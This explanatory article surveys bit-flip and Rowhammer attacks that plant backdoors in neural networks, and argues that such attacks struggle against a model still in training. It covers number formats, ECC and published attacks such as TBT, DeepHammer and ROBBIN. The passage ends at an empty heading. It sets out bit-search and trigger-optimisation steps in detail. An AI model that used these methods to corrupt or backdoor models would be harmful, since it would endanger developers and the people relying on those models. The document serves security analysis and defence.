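# Why targeted bit-flip backdoor attacks struggle against a model still in training

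## Bit flips, backdoors and what changes while a model trains

A bit-flip attack changes individual bits of a neural network's weights in computer memory. Each flip turns a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse, without the program having written the change. Since 2019, researchers have shown in the laboratory that a handful of well-chosen flips can wreck an image classifier, and that a few dozen can give it a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the attacker triggers it.

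Most of this work concerns finished models, whose weights no longer change. The attacker reads the weights, calculates which bits matter, and flips them. While a large model is training, its weights change at every step, the training system spreads them over thousands of devices, and the developer does not normally publish them. How much this protects the model depends on how computers store numbers, how memory chips fail, and what a training step does to a corrupted value.

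### A weight as a stored number

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding, layer after layer, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Large language models have billions of them. Each weight occupies a fixed number of bits, and two formats matter here. FP32 uses 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa. BF16 uses 16 bits, with the same sign bit and the same eight exponent bits but only seven for the mantissa. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ZipCCL*, describe BF16 as the most common format in the training of large language models. In both formats the stored number, leaving aside a few special cases such as zero and infinity, is

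value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa

The exponent sets the rough size of the number, and the mantissa sets its precise value within that range. For example, a weight of 0.02 is 1.28 × 2^−6, so its exponent field holds 127 − 6 = 121, or 01111001 in binary. The effect of a single flip on this weight depends almost entirely on which bit is flipped.

| Bit that flips | Change | New value of the weight |
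|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.02 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 to 1 | about 7 × 10^36 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 0.32 |
| Second-lowest exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 0.08 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 to 0 | 0.01 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0 to 1 | about 0.028 |
| Lowest mantissa bit, BF16 | 0 to 1 | about 0.0201 |

The four exponent bits missing from the table are all 1s, and flipping any of them shrinks the weight by a factor of at least 256, which for most purposes deletes it. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit in FP32 changes the weight by about two billionths. The highest exponent bit is dangerous because it is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, and setting it to 1 produces an extremely large number or one the format cannot represent. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) drew attention to this asymmetry with a similar example, a weight of 0.15625.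 Flipping a mantissa bit barely changes that weight, while flipping the highest exponent bit raises it to 1.25 × 2^125.

A flip of that size is useful for breaking a model, but a backdoor usually needs finer changes because the model has to keep working.

### Backdoors, triggers and how researchers score them

A backdoor, which many papers call a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen, such as a small patch of pixels in the corner of an image. The model classifies images without the trigger about as well as before, but assigns images with the trigger to the class the attacker picked. For example, it might classify a picture of a ship with the patch as a bird.

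Researchers therefore report both accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that produce the output the attacker wants. Clean accuracy should hardly drop, since a visible drop would prompt someone to investigate. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), which presents one of the first attacks to plant a backdoor by flipping bits, uses both measures. A success rate needs to be compared with chance, because in a test with ten equally common classes, a clean model would already put about a tenth of the images in the target class.

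In older backdoor attacks, the attacker slips doctored examples into the training data or publishes an infected model for others to download. Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues point out in *DeepVenom* that both methods fail when the victim has checked the data and the source of the model. Bit flips bypass those checks because they can corrupt the weights even when the data is clean and the code is untouched.

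### Rowhammer

Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) holds each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row of cells at regular intervals. Rowhammer is repeated access to rows of memory that flips bits in neighbouring rows. Each access makes the neighbouring cells leak a little faster, and if a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit changes. Only some cells are susceptible, and each row has a minimum number of accesses within one refresh interval needed to cause any flips. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) first documented the effect. It covered 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014, and 110 of them showed such errors, according to *RowHammer* (2016), a later summary by the same authors. The effect is a security problem because a program can alter data it has no permission to touch by reading its own memory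 very often.

Mutlu's *Retrospective* (2023) recounts how manufacturers have since changed both memory controllers and chips. *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) lists the usual precautions: refreshing threatened rows early, slowing down programs that access a row too often, or keeping different users' data physically apart. But memory cells keep shrinking, and smaller cells hold less charge and disturb one another more easily. *JENGA* (2026) still describes this trend as a critical concern for current and future memory.

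### Error-correcting code

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let it correct small errors and detect some larger ones. Servers commonly add eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. When the processor reads the data back, the memory controller recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one of the 64 bits has flipped, the mismatch identifies which one, and the controller corrects it before the program uses the data. If two have flipped, the controller detects the error but cannot repair it, which usually causes an error report or a crash. Three or more flips in the same group can go undetected or lead the controller to "correct" the wrong bit.

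This makes every change harder for an attacker. A single flip has no effect, a double flip reveals the attack, and only a particular combination of flips in one small group gets through. But OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, warns in a security notice of an attack on graphics processors that overwhelms ECC, although ECC had stopped two earlier ones.

### One step of training

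Training adjusts the weights over many small steps. The standard procedure keeps two copies of each weight. The optimizer updates the higher-precision copy, called the master weights and normally stored in FP32, at each step. The network computes with a lower-precision working copy, now usually in BF16. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos et al., 2017) introduced this procedure for FP16, a different 16-bit format.

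1. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of training examples using the working copy, and the program calculates a loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs were.
2. In the backward pass, the program calculates the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly.
3. The optimizer updates the master weights. In the simplest version, the new weight is w − η × g, where w is the old weight, g its gradient and η the learning rate, a small number that limits the size of the step. Most optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, which belong to the optimizer state.
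4. The program rounds the new master weights to 16 bits and so makes a new working copy for the next step.

Training uses two copies of the weights because single updates are tiny. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. An update of 0.00001 is too small to reach the next one, so a model that stored its weights only in BF16 would round it away every time. The FP32 master weight is precise enough to keep it. If the updates all push upwards, the working copy stays the same for eight steps and jumps to the next BF16 value on the ninth. Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech recognizer without the master copy, applying updates straight to 16-bit weights, and it lost 80% of its accuracy relative to the normal version. Their experiment used FP16, which has three more mantissa bits than BF16 but a much narrower range. In *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training*,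 Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues (2019) kept the FP32 master weights when they moved to BF16, and their results matched full FP32 training. Master copies are common but not universal. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), short fine-tuning runs with large steps often work with BF16 alone.

A large training run is spread across many devices. In the scheme that Lin and colleagues describe as fully sharded, each device stores only its part, or shard, of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. For each calculation, the devices collect the weights they need from one another, and then they update their own shards. A weight may therefore exist as one FP32 master value on one device and as short-lived BF16 copies on many others. Other schemes give every device a full copy of the model or split individual layers into pieces.

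Pre-training and fine-tuning both use this same step. Pre-training starts from random weights and is very expensive. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Developers who fine-tune an image classifier typically replace its last layer and then retrain either the final few layers or all of them. The starting point matters a great deal to an attacker. Many fine-tuning runs begin from a model that anyone can download, so an outsider knows the exact starting weights. In pre-training, an outsider doesn't know the weights unless the developer discloses the random starting values or saves an intermediate version where others can read it.

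### The outside attacker and the four needs

An attacker who works for the developer or can edit the training program doesn't need bit flips, because they can change the weights directly. An outside attacker has no staff access and controls neither the code nor the training data. At most, they can run an ordinary program on hardware the victim also uses, as another customer of the same cloud provider might. The attacker has roughly this access in the published attacks, most of which run the attacker's program on the victim's own machine. Whether an outsider could get that close to a large training run is a separate question.

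To leave a backdoor in the final model, an attacker who flips bits during training must know the weights' values and where the chosen bits are in memory, have a way to flip those bits, and cause an effect that lasts until training ends.

The attacker uses the values of the weights to calculate which bits to flip. TBT and *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020), which flips bits to ruin a model's accuracy, both assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's exact weights and structure. Even a small change in a weight can alter the effect of a flip. Flipping the second-lowest exponent bit of 0.02 from 0 to 1 gives 0.08, four times as much. Suppose training has meanwhile moved the weight to 0.035. Its exponent field is now 122, so the same bit is already 1, and flipping it gives 0.00875, a quarter of the weight. A vulnerable memory cell may also flip only from 0 to 1, in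 which case the attack would now do nothing. Cai and colleagues conclude that the gradient-based search used in earlier attacks does not work during training, when the weights are unknown and keep changing. The attacker can instead train a substitute model and search that, but it has to resemble the victim's model closely enough for the same bits to have the same effect.

Knowing which bit to flip is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know where it is stored. The operating system decides which physical memory a program receives, and if the model is sharded, the attacker must also know which device holds the weight. Hong and colleagues distinguish a "surgical" attacker, who can hit an intended location, from a "blind" one, who cannot tell where a flip lands, and they judge that the blind attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the weights. In their tests on finished models, flips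 at uncontrolled locations could still severely reduce accuracy, because so many weights have an exponent bit that is dangerous to flip. A backdoor, however, depends on flipping a specific set of bits.

An attacker can flip a target bit only if it is stored in a vulnerable memory cell, close to memory the attacker can access, on hardware whose protections and ECC do not stop the attempt. A backdoor usually requires several flips, and all of them have to succeed.

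The attack needs a lasting effect, and this is where training differs most from ordinary use. Rowhammer does not damage the chip, and writing the correct value back removes the error. In a finished model, the flipped bit stays until someone reloads the weights from disk, which may be long enough for the attacker's purpose. During training, the program replaces the working copy of the weights at every step, so an error there disappears quickly, though it may first distort a gradient. An error in the master weights carries over, and each later update adds to or subtracts from the wrong value. Training on clean data can also erode a backdoor without restoring the original bits, through what is called catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses what the current data no longer reinforces.

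An attack during training can also have a more lasting effect than one on a finished model. If the corrupted behaviour survives until the developer saves the weights, it becomes part of the model and every copy made from those weights, rather than remaining a temporary memory error.

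## Experiments on finished models: how the attacks choose their bits

In the published attacks, the attacker uses an exact copy of the victim's weights to work out how flipping each bit would affect the network's output, then chooses which bits to flip. Nearly all the experiments use image classifiers, most of which store their weights as 8-bit integers, a compressed format that saves memory and computing time once training is over.

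### Random and targeted flips

An 8-bit weight has no exponent. The memory holds a whole number between −128 and 127, and the program multiplies it by a step size that all the weights in a layer share:

weight = step × (−128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + … + 2·b1 + b0)

Here b7 to b0 are the eight stored bits, and the step is the largest weight in the layer divided by 127. If the largest weight is 0.635, the step is 0.005, and the memory holds a weight of 0.02 as 4, or 00000100. Flipping b6 raises that weight to 0.34, flipping b7 lowers it to −0.62, and flipping b0 gives 0.025. A flip moves a weight by at most 128 steps, so it cannot produce the huge values that a floating-point exponent allows.

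This makes compressed networks hard to damage by accident. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) tested ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11 million weights, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the 8-bit version, 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Thirteen flips chosen by calculation, out of 93 million bits, lowered it from about 70% to 0.1%, the same as guessing. Yao and colleagues found the same contrast in a much smaller network, ResNet-20, where 100 random flips also lowered accuracy by less than one point. They also report that a single random flip in a compressed network has no visible effect 99% of the time.

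Floating-point networks are far more fragile. When Rakin and colleagues flipped the highest exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight in the uncompressed ResNet-18, the network stopped working. Training also uses floating-point formats, so random flips could damage a model during training, but an attacker would still need to choose specific bits to insert a backdoor.

### The bit search

The method in *Bit-Flip Attack*, called progressive bit search, is the starting point for much of the later work. It relies on the same backward pass that training uses, except that the attacker calculates the gradients and leaves the weights alone. With the gradients, the attacker can estimate the effect of any flip without performing it:

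change in loss ≈ gradient of the weight × change in the weight

Suppose the weight of 0.02 from the earlier example has a gradient of 3. Flipping b6 adds 0.32 to the weight, which would raise the loss by an estimated 0.96. Flipping b7 subtracts 0.64, which would lower the loss by an estimated 1.92. Flipping b0 would raise the loss by an estimated 0.015. An attacker who wants to ruin the network would therefore pick b6. If the gradient were −3, the estimates would change sign and the best choice would be b7.

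The full search repeats five steps:

1. The attacker runs a small sample of images through the network and calculates the loss and the gradients.
2. Within each layer, the attacker ranks the bits by the size of their estimated effect and picks the top one, as long as flipping it should raise the loss.
3. The attacker flips that bit in the copy, runs the images again, records the actual loss and restores the bit.
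4. After trying the best candidate from every layer, the attacker keeps the flip that raised the loss most.
5. The attacker recalculates all the gradients on the altered network and starts again, until accuracy has fallen far enough.

The trial in step 3 is necessary because the estimate is reliable only for small changes. Flipping b7 moves a weight by half the range that eight bits can express, so the real effect may differ considerably from the estimate. The recalculation in step 5 is necessary because each flip changes the signals passing through the network, and therefore the gradients of the other weights. When no single flip makes the loss worse, the search tries combinations of two or more, according to *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023).

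Each of these steps depends on the exact weights. A bit's current value determines whether flipping it adds to the weight or subtracts from it. The gradient of one weight depends on the values of others, since the backward pass multiplies by the weights in the layers between that weight and the output. The trial measures the loss of the entire network with one bit changed, so an error anywhere in the copy can change which bit is chosen. The loss also depends on the victim's original weights, because Rakin and colleagues compared the damaged network's outputs with those of the clean network rather than with the correct labels. The weights in a layer share a step size, so if the largest weight grows, the step grows with it, and other weights in that layer may round to different integers with different bits.

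The attacker needs much less information about the data than about the model. *Bit-Flip Attack* requires full access to the weights and gradients, but it assumes no access to the training images, the training method or its settings. Its search used 128 or 256 test images, and the attack weakened only slightly with 16. *ZeBRA* (2021) generates synthetic images for the search, so the attacker needs no real ones and withholding the data offers little protection.

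### DeepHammer: keeping to the bits that memory can flip

Progressive bit search treats every bit as equally easy to flip. DeepHammer, by Yao and colleagues, restricts the search to bits that can flip in the victim's memory. They first tested the memory and recorded which positions flip and in which direction. They then divided the weights into pages, the 4-kilobyte blocks in which an operating system allocates memory. One page holds 4,096 eight-bit weights, or 32,768 bits.

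Each round begins with the same gradient ranking and trial flips, which produce a list of candidate bits ordered by the damage they do. The attacker checks each candidate in order against the record of the memory. If an available page has a susceptible cell at the right position that flips in the right direction, the attacker adds the bit to the plan. Otherwise, the attacker moves to the next candidate. The attacker then recalculates the gradients and starts the next round from the network with all the chosen flips in place.

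Yao and colleagues tried this on 12 combinations of network and dataset, covering both images and spoken commands. Between 2 and 24 flips reduced every network to roughly the accuracy of guessing. The restriction increased the number of flips needed, by an amount that varied between networks. ResNet-18 on ImageNet took at least 24 flips, compared with a median of 13 in the unrestricted search, while ResNet-20 took at least 21, compared with 20. The attack gets harder when fewer cells are susceptible. When Yao and colleagues kept only 1% of the susceptible cells in their record, the attack on ResNet-20 lowered accuracy to about 16%, not the 10% they aimed for. With 0.1% of the cells it failed. ResNet-20 occupies few pages of memory, so there are few places to look for a match.

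For VGG-16, a larger image classifier, the search found separate sets of 13, 18 and 20 flips that each reduced accuracy to about 11%. Yao and colleagues then assumed that the operating system protected the most damaging bits, and searched again. After ten rounds of this, the attack was hardly weaker. An attacker who can read the weights therefore has many sets to choose from, but these sets are so rare among all possible combinations that 100 random flips miss them.

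Unexpectedly, extra flips outside the planned set tended to reduce the damage. The planned flips work together, and Yao and colleagues warn that missing one or flipping the wrong bit can spoil the result.

DeepHammer destroys accuracy on ordinary inputs and plants no backdoor or trigger. The broken networks tended to put almost every image in one class, and the attacker could influence which class. When Yao and colleagues ran the search on images from a single class, 18 flips were enough to send 99.63% of all test images to one class. But the owner of a classifier that gives nearly every input the same label would soon notice that it was broken.

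### TBT: a backdoor in the last layer

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must calculate changes that achieve both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. In TBT, Rakin and colleagues do this by changing only the last layer, which scores each class by adding up weighted signals from the neurons before it.

The attacker first uses a sample of images to calculate the gradients of all the weights that feed the target class's score, and keeps the neurons whose weights have the largest gradients. These neurons have the most influence over that class.

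The attacker next creates the trigger, a small patch of pixels. Without changing the network's weights, the attacker adjusts these pixels until the chosen neurons respond to the patch with an unusually large value, which Rakin and colleagues set at 10. Mathematically, the attacker looks for the patch x that minimizes |g(x) − 10|², where g(x) is the output of the chosen neurons.

Only now does the attacker look for bits. Gradient descent adjusts the chosen last-layer weights to minimize the sum of two losses:

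loss (clean images, correct classes) + loss (images with the trigger, target class)

This gives each chosen weight a new value. The attacker compares the old and new values in binary and selects every bit that differs as one to flip. Changing a stored 4 (00000100) to a 7 (00000111) takes two flips, while changing it to a 3 (00000011) takes three. TBT therefore derives its flips from the new weights rather than testing bits one by one, as progressive bit search does.

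That difference is meaningful only if the old values are correct. The trigger depends on them just as much, since it works through all the layers before the last one. If those layers change, the patch may no longer activate the neurons that the attacker selected. The method was designed for a network whose weights are fixed, and Cai and colleagues later found that neither TBT nor a successor, ProFlip, transferred to a network being fine-tuned.

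In the best-known result, Rakin and colleagues inserted a backdoor into an 8-bit ResNet-18 by flipping 84 of its roughly 88 million bits. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and a trigger covering about a tenth of each image. The attack success rate was 91.93%, but accuracy on clean images fell from about 91.9% to 82.28%, a loss that an attentive owner could detect. Changing more weights reduced this loss but required many more flips.

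| Weights changed | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.54% | 79.70% |
| 24 | 84 | 82.28% | 91.93% |
| 97 | 413 | 89.09% | 93.23% |
| 188 | 803 | 89.23% | 95.62% |

The choice of target class also made a large difference. With about 150 changed weights, the attack succeeded 98.96% of the time for one class with almost no loss of clean accuracy, while for another it succeeded 80.82% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Rakin and colleagues suspect that the patch works badly when it sits away from the part of the image that matters for the class, and moving it improved several of the weak results. A backdoor of this kind can therefore work while barely changing clean accuracy, but 84 flips did not achieve that in the published test.

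### Fitting a backdoor to real memory

TBT assumes that the attacker can flip any bit. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, compared this assumption with real memory. In a 128-megabyte area of an older type of memory, DDR3, they could flip about 0.036% of the cells. They then estimated how likely an attacker is to find a page with susceptible cells at exactly the positions the plan requires. Slightly simplified, their formula is

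probability ≈ 1 − (1 − (n/S)^k)^N

where n is the number of susceptible cells in a page, S the number of bits in a page, k the number of required positions and N the number of pages to choose from. With n = 34 and both S and N equal to 32,768, an attacker who needs one particular bit in a page is almost certain to find a match. For two bits the probability is about 3%, and for three it is about 0.003%. Even these figures are generous. The memory they measured averaged about 12 susceptible cells per page, and the formula ignores the direction in which a cell flips.

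This is a serious problem for TBT because its flips are close together. In the smaller networks, the whole last layer fits in one page. Tol and colleagues reproduced the attack and kept only the flips their memory could produce. On ResNet-20, one of 44 flips remained, and the success rate fell from 95.43% to 4.71%. On ResNet-18, one of 95 remained, and the success rate was 48.12%.

Their own method spreads the flips out, with at most one intended flip per page. They divide the weights into as many groups as there are flips to make, with each group covering at least one full page, and select the weight with the largest gradient in each group. They then adjust those weights and the trigger together, using a weighted sum of the same two losses as TBT. At intervals they reduce each weight's change to a single bit, the highest one that differs. The loss jumps each time, and further adjustment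 brings it down again.

The attack took 10 flips on a ResNet-20 with 2.2 million bits. When Tol and colleagues carried it out on real memory, it succeeded 92.67% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 91.78% to 89.04%. That network is very small, and larger ones needed more flips. ResNet-18 needed 99, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet needed 1,475, with clean accuracy dropping by about seven points. Large language models have many times more weights than any of these networks, and these experiments provide no evidence that ten flips would be enough for one.

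Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of flips. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 flips for ProFlip (2021) on ResNet-20. It lists TBT's 84 flips under the same network, although TBT reports that result for ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many weights. OneFlip (2025) plants a backdoor in some full-precision networks by flipping one bit. Its setting is closer to training than that of the 8-bit attacks, because master weights are usually stored in FP32.

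An attacker who tries to flip one bit, however, will usually flip others too, because disturbing a row of memory flips every susceptible cell in it. In FP32, a stray flip in an exponent can do great harm. Roy and colleagues retested OneFlip on three memory modules. On the module with the fewest susceptible cells, it performed well on ResNet-20. On the other two, the success rates were 83.2% and 66.7%, and clean accuracy fell to 77.7% and 64.2%. On VGG-16, clean accuracy fell as low as 52.5%. Roy and colleagues had a competing method to promote, so their tests are weaker evidence than an independent replication. Still, their explanation is plausible, and it would apply to any attack designed around a single flip without accounting for the others.

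ROBBIN makes the stray flips part of the attack. Roy and colleagues score every bit by the size of the gradient and the importance of the bit's position. For every pairing of a page of weights with a page of memory, they add up the scores of all the bits that would flip. They then take the 20 most promising memory pages for each page of weights, apply all the flips to a copy of the network, and test it. The attack reached success rates of about 90% on all three modules, with clean accuracy above 83%. It needs far more flips than OneFlip, between 70 and 434 in the 8-bit networks, but the attacker no longer has to prevent the unwanted ones.

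Two control experiments by Roy and colleagues show how much the careful selection contributes. In the first, they matched weights to memory pages at random and could not raise the success rate above 50% without losing more clean accuracy than their limit allowed. This is the closest these papers have to a test of random flips for a backdoor. In the second, they kept the weights out of all the susceptible pages, so no bits could flip. The trigger alone still sent 62% of images to the target class in the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 49% in the FP32 version, compared with 95% and 90% with the flips. A 90% success rate therefore overstates what the flips achieve when the attacker has also optimized the trigger.

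*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) applies the same selection method to a new kind of target, a computer whose graphics processor shares memory with the main processor. The attack averaged an 88.9% success rate and 86.3% clean accuracy over six combinations of network and number format. The attacker must be able to follow the victim's program as it loads the network and pause it at certain moments. BridgeHammer does not reach separate graphics cards, which copy the weights into their own memory. Another attack, GPUHammer, targets that memory.

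### What the attacks still assume

The table compares the attacks by what they achieved and what the attacker had to know. "Memory map" means a record of which cells flip, and in which direction, on the particular chip that holds the weights. The OneFlip figures come from the retest by Roy and colleagues.

| Attack | Network | Flips | Result | Required knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bit-Flip Attack* | ResNet-18, 8-bit | 13 | Accuracy falls to 0.1%; no backdoor | Exact weights, sample images |
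| DeepHammer | 12 network and dataset combinations, 8-bit | 2–24 | Accuracy close to guessing; no backdoor | Exact weights, sample images, memory map |
| TBT | ResNet-18, 8-bit | 84 | 91.9% success, 82.3% clean accuracy | Exact weights, sample images |
| Tol and colleagues | ResNet-20, 8-bit | 10 | 92.7% success, 89.0% clean accuracy | Exact weights, sample images, memory map |
| Tol and colleagues | ResNet-50, 8-bit | 1,475 | 96.2% success, 68.9% clean accuracy | Exact weights, sample images, memory map |
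| OneFlip | ResNet-20, FP32 | 1 intended | 66.7% and 83.2% success on the two weaker modules | Exact weights, memory map |
| ROBBIN | ResNet-20 and VGG-16, 8-bit and FP32 | 70–434 in 8-bit | About 90% success, over 83% clean accuracy | Exact weights, memory map |
| BridgeHammer | ResNet-20, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, 8-bit and FP32 | Selected as in ROBBIN | 88.9% success, 86.3% clean accuracy on average | Exact weights, memory map, the victim's software |

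Between 2019 and 2026, researchers removed several of the early restrictions. The attacks no longer require every bit to be flippable, they work on full-precision weights as well as compressed ones, and they tolerate stray flips. The last column hardly changed, except for the addition of the memory map. Tol and colleagues state that their attack does not work if the attacker cannot see inside the model, because a backdoor is harder to achieve than a loss of accuracy.

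The researchers justify white-box access by noting that training is expensive, so many services run a finished model that anyone, including an attacker, can download. Yao and colleagues add that an attacker might extract private weights through information leaks. The first argument is a good one for a service built on a public model, but it does not cover a model its developer has never released.

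The attacks also assume that the weights don't change. Tol and colleagues state this assumption, and Roy and colleagues consider ROBBIN most relevant to services that load a model once and use it for a long time. The attacker plans the flips in advance, and a ROBBIN plan is specific to one set of weights on one particular memory module. DeepHammer's search took about two minutes to find a set of flips for networks that are tiny by current standards. That delay is not a problem when the weights are fixed, but during training they change at every step.

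The networks in these experiments are also all small compared with a modern language model. Roy and colleagues extended their tests to an 8-bit ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the attack had a 97.7% success rate and lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points, but they leave language models to future work.

In all these attacks, the flips disappear when someone reloads the weights from disk. Roy and colleagues point out that this also helps the attacker, since an inspector who loads a fresh copy to look for a backdoor will find nothing. Monitoring the running model might reveal their attack, but they did not test this.

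## Calculation and random-fault experiments: what training does to a chosen bit

Training can spoil a planned attack before the flip by changing the chosen bit, or by leaving the bit as it was but changing the effect of flipping it from what the attacker calculated. After the flip, further training may undo the change. Arithmetic with a single weight roughly estimates how long each of these takes, and measurements from real training runs help to check the estimates.

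### How long a bit keeps its value

If each training step changes the earlier weight of 0.02 by 0.00001, one update moves it past roughly 5,400 FP32 numbers, since neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0000000019 apart. Each step therefore scrambles about the lowest 13 of the 23 mantissa bits in the master weight. An attacker who misses a single update and doesn't know its exact size can only guess those bits.

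The BF16 working copy changes much more slowly. Neighbouring BF16 values are 0.00012 apart at this size, so updates that all point the same way move the weight to the next value about every 12 steps. The exponent changes only when the weight crosses a power of two. The nearest are 0.015625, about 440 such updates below, and 0.03125, about 1,100 above.

The table gives the number of updates, all in one direction, before each bit first changes.

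| Bit of the weight 0.02 | Weight falls | Weight rises |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 13 mantissa bits, FP32 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest mantissa bit, BF16 | 5 | 9 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 440 | 340 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 440 | 1,100 |
| Second-lowest exponent bit | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 1,200 | 10,500 |
| Sign bit | 2,000 | never |
| Highest exponent bit | about 200,000 | about 200,000 |

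Real updates rarely all point the same way. If each update moved the weight up or down at random, the typical distance after n updates would be √n × 0.00001, and the weight would need around 190,000 updates to drift as far as the nearest power of two. Most weights in a real run probably fall between these two cases.

Training changes the low mantissa bits first, and these are the least useful to an attacker. Exponent bits keep their values for hundreds or thousands of updates. The constant movement of the weights therefore protects the model less than it first appears to, at least against an attack plan that uses only the high bits.

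How soon training can change a chosen bit depends on the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, typically moves a weight by the learning rate or less at each step. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained language models from scratch with peak learning rates between 0.0002 and 0.001. For a weight near 0.02, an update of 0.0002 is larger than the gap between BF16 values, so the working copy could change at every step and its exponent could change after 22 steps. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, took 11.6 seconds per step on one graphics processor, so 22 steps would take about four minutes. DeepHammer's search took two minutes for networks a small fraction of that size. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which is common in reinforcement learning, the same exponent would last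 for at least 4,400 steps.

### How many weights change at each step

The best counts of changed weights come from reinforcement learning, which trains a language model on text it has generated, using a score for each answer. Separate machines generate the text, so the system has to send them the new weights regularly. Engineers want to know how many weights have actually changed because they could avoid sending the rest.

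Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, compared the BF16 weights before and after every optimizer step in five models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. At a learning rate of 0.000003, about 99% of the weights did not change from one step to the next. The share was above 98% at every step of a 400-step run, and it was also above 98% when they compared weights eight steps apart. The weights stayed the same because almost all the updates were too small to show in BF16, even though about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient. A single update changes the BF16 value only if it is larger than about 1/256 of the weight, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02.

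*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a model with 30 billion weights trained with five versions of reinforcement learning, each step changed more than 99.4% of the FP32 master weights but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the BF16 weights. In models of up to 671 billion weights, at least 98% of the BF16 weights stayed the same at each step. The same weights also tended to change repeatedly. By the tenth step, about three quarters of the weights that changed had changed before.

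Fewer weights change per step when the learning rate is smaller. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that 0.4% to 0.5% of the BF16 weights changed per step in a model with 1.7 billion weights, at a learning rate of 0.000001. It estimates that a weight drifting steadily in one direction crosses to a new BF16 value every 50 to 200 steps. More weights change in FP16, which has a longer mantissa than BF16. In *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026), the first round of reinforcement learning changed 9.21% of the weights in FP16 and 1.16% in BF16.

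A BF16 number is the upper half of an FP32 number, apart from rounding, so these counts also indicate how stable the sign, exponent and top mantissa bits of the master weights are. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that between 36% and 92% of BF16 weights had the same value at the end of an entire reinforcement learning run as at the start. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers, left far fewer weights unchanged, typically between 0.6% and 18.8%. If a reinforcement learning run begins from a public model, an outsider who has only the public weights would therefore know a large share of the upper bits correctly throughout.

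None of these papers counted the weights that change at each step of pre-training, but the learning rate allows a rough estimate. According to *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026), an update the size of the learning rate rounds away in BF16 if the weight is more than 256 to 512 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0002, that limit is between 0.05 and 0.1, so a single update of that size can change a weight of 0.02. Actual updates are often smaller than the learning rate. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) measured training runs for models that control robots. In runs that stored weights only in BF16, at a learning rate of 0.0001, a step changed between 1% and 21% of the weights. A run with FP32 master weights would probably change more, because small updates accumulate in the master copy until they are large enough to change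 the BF16 value. Pre-training should therefore change a much larger share of the working copy at each step than reinforcement learning does.

### Why a stable bit can stop being useful

A bit that keeps its value can still become the wrong bit to flip, because its effect depends on the other weights. Suppose the weight w = 0.02 feeds a neuron whose signal then passes through a second weight, v. For an input x, the contribution to the output is

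v × w × x

Flipping the second-lowest exponent bit of w raises it from 0.02 to 0.08 and so changes the output by 0.06 × v × x. If v is 0.001, the output rises slightly. After 200 downward updates of 0.00001, v is −0.001, and the same flip lowers the output by the same amount. By then w might also have moved by 0.002 without changing its exponent, so an attacker who checked only the chosen bit would find it unchanged.

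In a real network, each training step slightly changes billions of weights, and the attacker's bit search depends on all of them. A backdoor is more sensitive to these changes than an attack on accuracy, because its bit flips also have to match a trigger that the attacker optimized for the old weights.

How quickly a copy's gradients go out of date is harder to measure than how often a bit changes, and the BF16 counts don't settle it. In a run that changes fewer than 1% of the weights in the working copy per step, the network's behaviour presumably changes little between steps, so gradients from a recent copy would still be a useful guide. An outsider, however, has no recent copy. Over a whole run, training changes the network's behaviour considerably, even if most of the exponents stay the same. Bit stability is therefore necessary for an attack planned in advance but doesn't guarantee success.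 Cai and colleagues measured both bit stability and attack success while fine-tuning image classifiers, which is a more direct test than any calculation with a single weight.

### A flip in the working copy

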